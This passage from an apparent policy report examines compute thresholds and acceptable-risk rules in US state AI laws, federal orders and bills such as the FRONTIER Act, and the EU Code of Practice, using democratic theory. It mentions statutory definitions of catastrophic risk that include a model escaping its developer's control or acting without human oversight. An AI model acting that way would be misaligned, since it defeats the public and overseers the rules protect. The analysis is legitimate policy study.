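The Illinois act also encourages, but does not require, frontier developers to report critical safety incidents involving foundation models below the threshold. The three laws require incident reports only for models above 10^26, so these voluntary reports could give legislators some evidence on whether the threshold is too high.

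### OpenAI and "reverse federalism"

OpenAI welcomed the Illinois law in an opinion article in the Daily Herald, calling it "reverse federalism in action". The company wrote that it had appreciated the chance to "engage with Illinois policymakers as the bill took shape", and it praised the audits as the law's most significant step.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, used the phrase in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) to describe a process in which states pass laws that "mirror one another" until they amount to a national standard, which Congress could then adopt. He said the state laws should all include a published safety framework with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. Without discipline, he warned, the country would get "policy creep" and a patchwork of laws that would divert developers' resources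 from safety. He also argued that states should leave highly technical reviews of models to federal experts.

Lehane wrote that democratic governments, and not AI companies alone, should make the critical decisions about frontier safety, but his plan leaves most states few decisions to make. A legislature that follows it can adopt or decline the shared elements, but setting a different threshold or a limit on acceptable risk would be the kind of divergence he warns against. OpenAI has at least been consistent in preferring uniformity, since Niedermeyer made the same complaint about a patchwork in April. The company also supported SB 315 even though it is directly subject to the law's audits.

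### One number in three states

Lawyers who advise AI companies tend to describe the outcome as a common standard. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds the same "core regulatory template" in all three states, and Crowell & Moring call the result "essentially a national framework". Because the definitions are identical, a company has to add up its training compute only once. If one state counted only the main training run, a model pre-trained with 8 × 10^25 operations and refined with another 3 × 10^25 would be covered by two of the laws but not the third. The shared definitions have also left states free to try different duties, as New York did with its supervising office and Illinois with its audits.

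The less flattering reading is that New York and Illinois copied most of this without considering it afresh. The two statutes use nearly identical wording, including the phrase "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". The Illinois act goes straight from its title to its definitions and gives no reason for 10^26. The figure came from President Biden's executive order and had appeared in SB 1047, the RAISE Act and SB 53 before Illinois adopted it.

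New York fits this account only in part. Its legislators voted for the 10^26 compute threshold in June 2025, three months before SB 53 became law, so they did not take it from that statute and probably took it from SB 1047. New York did copy SB 53's revenue test, but there is little evidence that this was an independent choice, because the governor reportedly wanted the whole California text, which included the test.

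Illinois legislators did more work than the 16 days suggest. In *Welch, House Democrats Deliver Nation-Leading AI Accountability Law*, House Speaker Emanuel Chris Welch credited a working group of House Democrats, and senators had a closely related bill in the same session. That bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Safety Measures Act* (2026), would have required the state's Department of Innovation and Technology to review the definitions and recommend updates. The enacted law requires only a general yearly report from the emergency management agency, starting in 2029, with recommended updates to the act, "if any". Legislators thus had a procedure for questioning the threshold and passed a weaker one. The 110–0 House vote could reflect either careful agreement or little scrutiny, but Illinois clearly made its own choice to include the audit and does not appear to have done the same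 with the threshold.

The shared figure will also be awkward to revise. California's first official advice on it is due by 1 January 2027, New York's first report a year later and Illinois's a year after that, and each legislature must then pass its own bill. Until all three have acted, a company that offers its models nationwide will in practice have to follow the state that covers the most models. One legislature could therefore extend the duties to smaller models by lowering its threshold. If it raised the threshold instead, such a company would get little relief until the other two did the same or Congress overrode all three.

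## US federal thresholds: executive orders and bills in Congress

Congress has not enacted a compute threshold. The figure of 10^26 in the three state laws comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. An order Trump signed in June 2026 relies on a classified test of hacking ability and gives no compute figure. Three proposals in Congress would put 10^26 into federal law, and two of them would also stop California, New York and Illinois from enforcing much of what they have passed.

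### A placeholder that outlived its order

Biden's Executive Order 14110 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make demands on industry for national defence. Companies training very large models had to notify the federal government and share their safety test results with the Commerce Department, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

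The order required the Secretary of Commerce, in consultation with other departments, to define which models were large enough and to keep the definition up to date. Until the Secretary did so, the threshold was 10^26 operations for models in general and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins.

The White House therefore chose both numbers, but only as a stopgap. The order didn't explain them or name the officials who had proposed them. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a lasting rule that kept 10^26, but hadn't finished it when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

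By then SB 1047 had already adopted the order's figure and its definition of a large computing cluster. After the revocation, three legislatures wrote the figure into statute, although the executive branch had abandoned it. Their votes gave it a democratic authority it had lacked, but none of them carried out the technical review that the Commerce Department was supposed to do first.

The states did not copy the lower threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models. At Heim and Koessler's price of $7 million for 10^25 operations, a training run of that size costs about $70,000, which many university laboratories could afford. Legislators who had promised to spare small developers had an obvious reason to leave the threshold out. But it partly addressed Newsom's objection that SB 1047 overlooked small, specialised models.

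### A secret test of hacking ability

The Trump administration had called concerns about AI safety "hand-wringing". Its position shifted after April 2026, when Anthropic showed its Mythos model to a limited group of companies and researchers. The model could reportedly find weaknesses in software quickly and at scale. Crowell & Moring report that the White House began meeting with the industry shortly afterwards to discuss what became Executive Order 14409.

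Trump signed that order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. It gave several agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified benchmark of the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to design a voluntary programme around it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

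A participating developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can strengthen their defences early. The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, which may happen before public release, although Crowell & Moring describe the period as coming before public release. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly bars its use to create a licensing requirement.

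Trump had planned to sign a similar order on 21 May but pulled back over concerns that it would "get in the way of" American competitiveness. The White House had already invited leading AI executives, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, identifies two notable changes between the versions. The May draft allowed the government 90 days of access, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14, and the final order allows 30. The White House also added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials consulted. The final access period is much closer to the 14 days some industry officials wanted than to the original 90, and it was set without a vote in Congress.

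Crowell & Moring consider Trump's order more far-reaching than Biden's because it encourages companies to give the government the models themselves. However, companies are free to refuse, whereas Biden's order required them to report. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the new arrangement "voluntary in form" and points to the institutions it sets up, including the benchmark and the review period before release.

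A capability test has advantages over a compute threshold. It can cover a small model that is good at hacking and leave out a huge one that is not, and better algorithms do not make it obsolete. The NSA director can also move the threshold as soon as the evidence changes, without waiting for a legislature. There are also reasons to keep the test questions secret, because developers could train their models on published ones, and hostile governments could learn from them which weaknesses American agencies know about.

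But unlike a compute threshold, a classified benchmark doesn't let a company work out whether a planned model will be covered. The company has to ask, probably after spending much of the training budget. The test also covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might not qualify. Outsiders cannot check whether the director treats two companies alike or has moved the threshold for reasons unrelated to risk. This leaves voters able to hold the president responsible for the order but unable to judge the most important decision made under it.

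These faults matter more because the government can also use compulsion. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to stop Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use its Fable 5 model. Bullock (2026), of the legal think tank LawAI, writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that in practice the company had to withdraw the model from the public. He argues that even if the decision was justified, officials improvised it from powers designed for other purposes and gave the company no due process. In his view, a programme run case by case at officials' discretion can never be as effective or as democratically legitimate as a well-designed statute.

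His complaint is more about discretion than secrecy, but secrecy gives officials more discretion because it is much harder for a company or a court to hold them to a classified standard than to a published one. Congress could address this by writing the standard itself or by telling an agency how to set one.

### The Senate bill: no new definition without a vote

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), on 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53. The bill would cover any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations, whatever its developer's revenue. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, which might use a different compute figure or drop compute, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. Such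 a resolution must pass both houses and either be signed by the president or get enough votes to override his veto.

Under S. 2938, the 10^26 threshold would stay unless Congress approved a new one, whereas in the EU a new figure takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. Members of Congress would at least have a finished proposal to vote on, while California's legislators get only advice. But the bill sets no deadline for the Secretary to review the definition or for Congress to vote on a proposal, so an outdated threshold could remain if either failed to act.

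The bill would require developers to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and give it whatever it needed, which could include a model's code, training data and parameters. Nobody could release a covered system without complying. The fine would be at least $1 million a day, whereas the state laws set only maximum fines.

After the tests, the department would give the developer a report on the risks and recommend precautions. The developer could then release the model even if the results were alarming. The programme's main purpose is to inform Congress. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight, drawing on the test results. The department would also prepare options for controlling superintelligent AI, including nationalisation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

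S. 2938 in effect uses compute as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler recommend, but leaves out their next step, in which test results determine the safeguards. Its sponsors would have Congress decide on safeguards later, with better evidence. This order is defensible for a legislature, provided that no developer releases a dangerous model in the meantime.

### From a discussion draft to the FRONTIER Act

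In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a nearly 300-page discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Bullock writes that Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept limits on state AI laws. Trahan said she came to support the bill because of Mythos. In July they turned its section on the most advanced models into a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

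Both proposals use the same threshold, 10^26 operations, to define a frontier model. One printed version of the FRONTIER Act gives the figure as "10✖26", which would be 260 operations, but the sponsors' summary confirms they mean 10^26. The proposals differ in which companies they cover and who could change the threshold.

| | S. 2938 | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
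| Company test for basic duties | None | Revenue over $50 million a year | None |
| Company test for fuller duties | None | Revenue over $500 million a year | Over three years, revenue over $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI |
| Who can change the compute figure | Congress, on the Energy Secretary's proposal | Congress, with yearly advice | A Commerce Department official can raise it; only Congress can lower it |
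| Limits on state laws | None | For three years | No end date |

The June draft followed the state laws closely, but its $50 million revenue test exempted smaller developers even from basic duties. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could have released a model trained with more than 10^26 operations without the short report that the state laws require. The FRONTIER Act dropped this test, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* notes that frontier developers of any size would have the basic transparency duties.

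The fuller duties in the July bill depend on spending as well as revenue. A company that spent $2 billion on AI over three years and had $300 million in revenue would have to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor. No state would require a framework from it, because its revenue is below $500 million a year. A company with almost no revenue would still be exempt from the bill's fuller duties, however much it spent.

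A third tier would cover developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. These developers would also need a federally licensed body to judge whether their precautions were adequate. Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, said tying the tiers to investment would limit the rules to "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)).

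### A threshold that an official could only raise

The June draft handled updates much as California does. From January 2028, the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a body in the Commerce Department, would have recommended changes to the definitions every year, and Congress would have had to legislate to adopt them. But the provisions on frontier models would have expired three years after enactment, so if Congress had passed the draft at the end of 2026, the director would have made recommendations only twice.

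Section 3(f) of the FRONTIER Act would instead let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Secretary of Commerce, "by regulation increase" the compute threshold, as well as the revenue and spending thresholds. At least every two years, the Under Secretary would have to decide whether an increase was warranted and publish the decision with its reasons. Any change would go through public comment and take effect at least 180 days after the final version was published.

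The bill does not let the Under Secretary lower the threshold, yet it directs the Under Secretary to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, leave out those that do not, and take better algorithms into account. If developers learned to train equally dangerous models with 3 × 10^25 operations, covering those models would require a lower threshold, which only Congress could adopt. Read literally, the clause would also prevent the Under Secretary from reversing an increase that turned out to be a mistake.

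The democratic argument for this asymmetry is that lowering the threshold places legal duties on more companies, which legislators may reasonably want to decide themselves, while raising it only removes duties. But the duties exist to protect the public, so removing them affects people too, and the bill would let an unelected official do it unless Congress intervened. Congress can overturn federal regulations, but it generally needs the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto, whereas the European Parliament can block a new EU figure by itself.

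SB 1047 would have let an agency raise or lower its compute threshold, while a fixed dollar test protected small developers. The same approach would suit the FRONTIER Act, whose spending tests already exempt small companies from its heavier duties. If the Under Secretary lowered the compute threshold, the newly covered developers would mostly have to file short reports and disclose incidents.

### A standard for acceptable risk and a power to stop a model

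Both House texts define acceptable risk more fully than the state laws do. Under both, precautions are adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. As in New York's amended act, catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

The standard could permit models that carry a small risk of catastrophe. On a simple calculation, a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1 trillion in damage counts as $1 billion, so a model expected to bring $2 billion in benefits would pass. The people who benefit might not be the people at risk. Legislators would choose how to weigh risks, and licensed assessors would have to estimate the probabilities.

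Bullock found the June draft unclear about what would happen if an assessor judged a company's precautions inadequate. The FRONTIER Act is clearer about the most serious cases. An assessor who finds that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary may then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use.

A first order would last up to 45 days. The Secretary would normally have to warn the company and give it a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too imminent. The company could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to show that the evidence supported the order. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding. Congress would receive a copy of every order within three days. Fines could reach $10 million a day, and anyone who deliberately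 broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

This bill comes closest of the federal proposals to an enforceable red line, though the Secretary would decide when a model had crossed it. Its trigger is an imminent catastrophic risk, which it defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so the Secretary would apparently need to show that a serious risk existed, but not that disaster was near.

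Because the power applies to frontier models, the compute threshold would also limit the government's ability to intervene in an emergency. If the Under Secretary raised the threshold to 10^27, the Secretary could no longer start proceedings against a model trained with 5 × 10^26. To address one way around the threshold, the bill extends an order stopping a large model to any later model, of any size, trained in substantial part on the first model's output. New York had a broader rule on such models but dropped it.

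The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The administration arguably used export controls for that purpose with Fable 5. It could not do so under the bill, although it might still use them by citing a different reason. Section 8 would give the executive a stronger power than it has now, but would require published grounds, time limits and court review.

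### What preemption would do to the states

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can also bar states from legislating on a subject. Both are called preemption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A five-year compromise had already failed. The moratorium would have covered most state laws restricting AI models or automated decisions and put almost nothing in their place, so the vote does not show that senators oppose preemption when it comes with federal duties.

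The June draft proposed such an exchange. It would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". It defined development to include deciding before release whether a model met "safety or capability thresholds". That would probably have prevented a state from reviving New York's ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, because developers would have to make that decision to comply.

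Under the draft, states could have kept their general laws and their rules on activities after a model's release, but it is hard to separate these from the laws it would have displaced. Bullock expects courts to look at what a law does, not just its wording. He cites a case in which the Supreme Court overturned a California ban on selling certain pig meat because the ban in effect controlled how slaughterhouses operated, which federal law regulated. He argues that under this approach the draft would also have displaced parts of Texas and Colorado AI law, and perhaps rules meant to protect children from chatbots, if companies could comply with those rules only by changing how they train models.

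Bullock was more worried about laws that states had not yet passed. State legislatures have found it much easier to act than Congress has, so a 2026 federal law might stay in place long after more capable models made stricter rules necessary. He called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought it would do more harm than good without a narrower preemption clause. He accepted that the federal government has far more money and expertise for overseeing auditors than a state does.

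The FRONTIER Act would preempt state law on fewer subjects, but with no time limit. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as the clause's targets. States could still protect minors, regulate how people use AI systems and set rules for their own purchases.

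The list of forbidden subjects does not include a simple ban on releasing dangerous models. Read literally, the bill might let a state enact such a ban but not require the tests, audits and reports that would help enforce it. A court might still find that the ban conflicted with the federal system. The wording is also unclear about models below the threshold. The clause refers to any "AI model", but the bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk from a frontier model. If the Under Secretary raised the threshold to 10^27, a model trained with 5 × 10^26 might be free of both federal and state duties, or states might again be able to require transparency about it. The wording on incident reports is broader, which makes it more likely that neither federal nor state reporting duties would apply.

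Supporters of preemption object to a "fifty-state patchwork", in the words of Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act. California, New York and Illinois already agree on the threshold, so this objection applies only to their other rules. The better democratic argument for preemption is that these models affect the whole country, and most Americans have no vote in those three states. Congress can represent all of them. But if Congress preempts the states and then fails to update its own law, no state legislature could fill the gap on the preempted subjects.

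### Where the bills stand

None of the three proposals had become law by the November 2026 elections. The Senate sent S. 2938 to its Commerce Committee in September 2025. Democrats on a House AI commission said the Great American AI Act draft did "not meet the enormity of the moment", according to Bullock. The House referred the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) to two committees in July 2026 (LegiScan's *US HB9925*).

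Eleven AI bills cleared committee in summer 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that the outgoing Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027, when the new Congress takes office, lapses and must be reintroduced.

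## What the votes authorised, and what they left to developers

Legislators in the EU, California, New York and Illinois have all voted for a compute threshold. Political philosophers have given several reasons why such a vote should carry more authority than a decision by experts or companies. Those reasons are strongest on the question of how much risk the public should bear, but the enacted laws barely address it. They define which models count as large and leave most other decisions to developers.

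### Why a vote should count

In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron starts from the fact that people need common rules even on matters they will still disagree about after honest argument. A majority vote is a fair way to set these rules because it gives each person's view equal weight and doesn't require anyone to pretend there is a consensus. Waldron also defends the size of legislatures, because hundreds of members from different places bring in more of a society's disagreements than one official could. Since these members share so few assumptions, they need a fixed text to argue over. He was writing mainly against judges who overrule legislatures, so applying his argument to agencies and companies takes a further step. But AI risk fits his description well, because people who accept the same evidence about scaling still disagree about how much to burden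 developers for a small reduction in the chance of a catastrophe.

John Locke made an older argument in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). The people grant a legislature the power "only to make laws, and not to make legislators", so it may not pass that power to anyone else. Read strictly, this would rule out the European Commission's power to amend the 10^25 threshold, because a delegated act changes the law itself. Modern constitutions are less strict. The EU's treaties let legislators delegate changes to the "non-essential elements" of a law, provided they set limits. By delegating the compute figure, Parliament and the Council treated it as non-essential. That is defensible when the figure is used only to select models for closer scrutiny, but delegating a decision about how many deaths to risk would be much harder to defend.

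In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), the philosopher of science Heather Douglas explains why even a technical-looking threshold involves such decisions. Inductive risk is the chance of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a hypothesis. One of her examples is a study of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic chemical. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver on three occasions between 1978 and 1990 and counted different numbers of tumours. Calling a borderline slide cancerous risks needless regulation, while calling it healthy risks harm to the public. How much evidence a pathologist should demand therefore depends partly on which mistake is worse, which no one can determine by examining the slides.

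A compute threshold involves the same two mistakes. Suppose that testing a model costs $5 million and would prevent $1 billion in damage if the model is dangerous. Testing is worth the money if the chance of danger is above 0.5 per cent. If the damage should count ten times as much, because it would fall on people who never agreed to the risk, the figure drops to 0.05 per cent, and the compute threshold should probably drop too. Engineers can help estimate the chance of danger, but they have no special authority to decide how much the harm to victims should count.

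Douglas's argument doesn't prove that legislators must choose the number, because an agency could weigh the two mistakes, and Douglas thinks scientists often have to do so themselves. The argument supports legislatures only when combined with Waldron's. Together, they imply that if expertise cannot settle which mistake is worse, and the public disagrees about it, a vote is a fair way to decide.

### Five tests

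These arguments suggest five tests for a threshold. Elected members should have voted on it. The people it affects should have had a say in electing them. Outsiders should have been able to follow the drafting before the vote. Somebody in authority should have explained the figure in public. And elected members should be able to change it, or take back the power to change it.

| | Vote on the figure | Voters represented | Publicity before adoption | Public reasons for the figure | Who can revise it |
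|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Parliament and Council, within a much longer Act | EU | Closed talks, then a public text | For using compute, but not for 10^25 | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Both houses | California | Amended drafts | None | State agency, with a board's approval |
| SB 53 | Both houses | California | Amended drafts and hearings | One finding, later deleted | Legislature and governor |
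| RAISE Act as amended | Both houses, twice | New York | Private deal, then a public bill | None | Legislature and governor |
| Illinois law | Both houses | Illinois | 16 days from new text to final vote | None | Legislature and governor |
| Biden's 2023 order | None | United States, through the president | None required | None | Secretary of Commerce |

Legislators voted on the thresholds in all these laws, but the laws do a poor job of explaining the numbers chosen. According to the findings at the start of SB 53, which AGORA reproduces, the law should track the frontier of AI research without burdening smaller companies behind it. That is a reason for a high threshold, but it would support 3 × 10^25 or 3 × 10^26 about as well as 10^26. The amended RAISE Act opens with ten findings, none of which mentions compute.

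On Douglas's view, this is a serious gap. Members who vote for a threshold of 10^26 operations accept a certain balance between needless tests and missed dangers, but nobody told them or their voters what it was. Their vote still gives the number legal authority, though it is weak evidence that they or the public would accept the risk from a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations.

The tests also conflict with each other. SB 53 best meets the test of revision by elected members, but its threshold is slow to change as a result. By contrast, the Secretary of Commerce could have replaced the figure in Biden's executive order without any vote. The EU's veto procedure is a compromise between these two approaches.

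### What counts as a catastrophe

Legislators have been more specific about harm than about compute. California's law and New York's amended act define a catastrophic risk in almost the same words. It is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of three things:

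- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- escaped the control of its developer or user

According to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), the Illinois law is very similar in scope and substance apart from its audits.

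The wording leaves out some large harms. A model that committed 30 unrelated thefts of $50 million each would cause losses of $1.5 billion, but no single incident would reach the limit. The New York State Senate's text of June 2025 did not require the losses to come from a single incident, so a court might have added the thefts together. The definition also seems to exclude a cyberattack that a human hacker directs closely with a model's help, however much damage it does. SB 1047 counted attacks on critical infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage, whether or not the model acted alone.

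The definitions became broader in another respect. An earlier version of SB 53 required more than 100 deaths, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, and New York's June text required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries. Both enacted laws use 50. New York's June text, however, banned some releases, while the figure in the enacted law determines only what developers must assess, report and write about.

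The EU's definition has no number. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 3* defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models that has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from a model's reach or from its effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". The Act's explanatory text, in Mishcon de Reya's copy, includes examples such as a chain reaction that affects an entire city. This covers much more than the American definitions, including disinformation and threats to democratic values, but it gives a developer less help in deciding whether a particular harm is big enough to count.

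None of these definitions states how likely a catastrophe must be before a release becomes unacceptable. Two companies trying to prevent an incident that would kill 100 people could use the same legislative definition of harm and still set very different limits. Suppose one releases its model only if the yearly chance is below 1 in 100, and the other only if it is below 1 in a million. At those limits, the first accepts one expected death a year and the second accepts one every 10,000 years.

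### Thresholds that developers write

SB 53 requires frameworks from large frontier developers but lets them set the capability thresholds themselves. A threshold might be a model's ability to guide a novice through making a pathogen. A framework must also cover the developer's precautions, its use of outside assessors, its security against theft and how it reviews all this before releasing a model. But the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the law "does not prescribe any particular standards". Developers have to explain "whether and how" they manage the risk.

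California's legislature acknowledged the limits of this approach in its last finding, which states that it intends to create more transparency, but that collective safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". New York's legislators adopted nearly the same sentence. The New York State Senate's text is slightly more demanding elsewhere. It requires developers to describe "in detail" how they "handle" each subject, while California asks how they "approach" it.

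A developer's threshold acquires legal force once its framework is in place, because both states require large developers to comply with their own frameworks. If a company promises in its framework not to release a model that passes a certain biology test, and then releases one, it has broken the law. Employees and journalists can compare the company's conduct with its published framework, although the company may redact trade secrets and security details.

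But this gives companies a reason to promise little. A firm that commits to stopping at a clear threshold can be fined for going on, whereas a breach is much harder to prove if the firm promised only to "consider further measures". Companies can also change their thresholds, and have 30 days after a material change to publish the new framework and a justification. Read literally, the law would let a company relax a threshold on 1 March, release a model on 10 March and explain the change at the end of the month. The risk assessment that the company must summarise at release might reveal the change earlier.

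Letting developers set thresholds in their own frameworks comes close, in effect, to the transfer of lawmaking power that Locke warned against. The people who would suffer from a badly chosen threshold are mostly outside the company, and no elected body has to approve the choice. It is not formally such a transfer, because a framework binds only the company that wrote it, and many laws ask firms to write their own safety plans.

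### Acceptable risk under the EU Code of Practice

The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the AI Act's code of practice, and published it in July 2025 after nine months and several rounds of comments from companies, civil society and other experts. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers models with systemic risk, requires more of developers than the state laws do, but like those laws it lets developers decide how much risk is acceptable.

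A provider that signs the Code must assess at least four risks. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, lists them as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the provider defines measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier the model has not reached. It must explain how it will use the tiers to judge whether the risk is acceptable, and add a safety margin for errors such as tests that miss some of a model's capabilities.

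Before release, the provider compares the model with these criteria. Under Measure 4.2 it may proceed with development, release or use only if it finds the risks acceptable. If it doesn't, it must take steps such as withholding or recalling the model, and must add safeguards and reassess the risks. It must also give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy of its framework and a report that justifies the release in detail and describes the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

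This is a stopping rule, which the state laws lack. CSET sees an advantage in making providers define their criteria beforehand, because they then can't loosen the criteria when they have to decide. This advantage is partial, since providers may update their frameworks, though they must record how and why. CSET also notes that providers choose the acceptable level of risk themselves and that commercial interests could make them less cautious. The public will often be unable to judge the result, because providers have to publish summaries only in limited circumstances.

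A template by METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, shows how much freedom developers still have. It offers sample wording for an "unacceptable" tier of cyber risk, based on a model's ability to carry out sophisticated attacks by itself. According to the template, the Code doesn't prescribe this wording and developers can customise it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) later gave more detailed guidance on a different matter, with a checklist for dividing the oversight, ownership, monitoring and checking of risk among people inside a company.

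The Code is voluntary, and Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign. Under AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, the Commission may ask any provider, signatory or not, to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate". If the Commission used this power because a company's criteria were too lax, officials would in effect be setting risk limits one model at a time, under a very general instruction from the legislature.

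### Whether the red lines disappeared

The laws and bills divide the main decisions as follows.

| | Who defines the harm | Who sets the capability threshold | Who may stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Legislature | Developer, within a legal ban on unreasonable risk | Developer, or a court if the attorney general sues |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | Legislature | Developer, within a legal ban on unreasonable risk | Developer, or a court if the attorney general sues |
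| SB 53 | Legislature | Developer | Developer |
| RAISE Act as amended | Legislature | Developer | Developer, apart from a filing requirement |
| Illinois law | Legislature | Developer, with a yearly outside audit | Developer |
| EU AI Act and Code | Legislature, in general terms | Provider | Provider or Commission |

In the American states, the compute trigger broadly survived as bills became law, while bans on unreasonably risky releases did not. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act both contained such a ban, and no state law now does, but the 10^26 threshold appears in both and in the laws that followed. New York removed its ban from an act that the governor had already signed, whereas in California the whole bill failed, and SB 53 was a new bill whose published versions in 2025 relied on transparency. Two cases are also too few to show that a compute threshold will always outlast a ban.

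The red line in the older texts was less definite than the term suggests, because neither legislature set a capability threshold or a maximum probability of disaster. The states did lose a legal prohibition and a court's power to enforce it before anyone was hurt. That loss matters because a court could have decided that a company's own threshold was unreasonable.

Both houses in California passed SB 1047 by large majorities, and the New York Senate passed the RAISE Act almost unanimously, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. In each state the ban failed only after the bill reached the governor, so unwillingness among legislators does not explain its failure.

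Europe doesn't fit the claim. The AI Act never contained a numerical limit on a model's risk, so legislators had none to remove, and it gives the Commission a power that no state has, to stop models. EU legislators are also still adding red lines of another kind. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The digital rights group EDRi complains in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that legislators rushed these bans and bypassed the Act's own procedure for reviewing its prohibitions. Still, legislators agreed on the bans within months. Anyone can recognise the banned outputs, which makes them easier to prohibit than a small chance of a disaster that has never happened.

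### Objections to relying on legislatures

Few legislators could say what 10^26 operations can produce, which may be a reason not to have them choose the compute threshold. The usual answer is that legislators should choose the ends and let experts choose the means. For instance, a legislature could decide how large a chance of 50 deaths it will tolerate, and an agency could work out which tests and which compute threshold would keep the risk below that level.

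This is a good reply, but SB 53 and the laws that followed it do almost the opposite. Their legislatures kept control of the compute figure, which is a means of finding risky models, and let companies decide how much risk is tolerable. The EU delegated the figure to the Commission and, through the Code, the level of risk to providers. Part of the reason is practical. Raman and colleagues point out that estimates for rare catastrophes are so uncertain that they may give a very wide range instead of a clear limit. They recommend "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety, and want governments, companies, researchers and civil society to work them out together. Uncertainty about the probabilities doesn't give companies any more authority than the public to decide how much risk is tolerable, and a legislature could adopt a rough, cautious limit and revise it later.

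A different complaint is that state legislators make rules for people who cannot vote for them. New York's act covers any frontier model developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state, which includes most models offered nationwide. The underlying problem, which Robert Goodin examines in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), is that a group cannot vote on who belongs to it without first knowing who may vote. Goodin argues that everyone whose interests a decision might affect should have a say, and he accepts that the electorate would then include almost everyone in the world.

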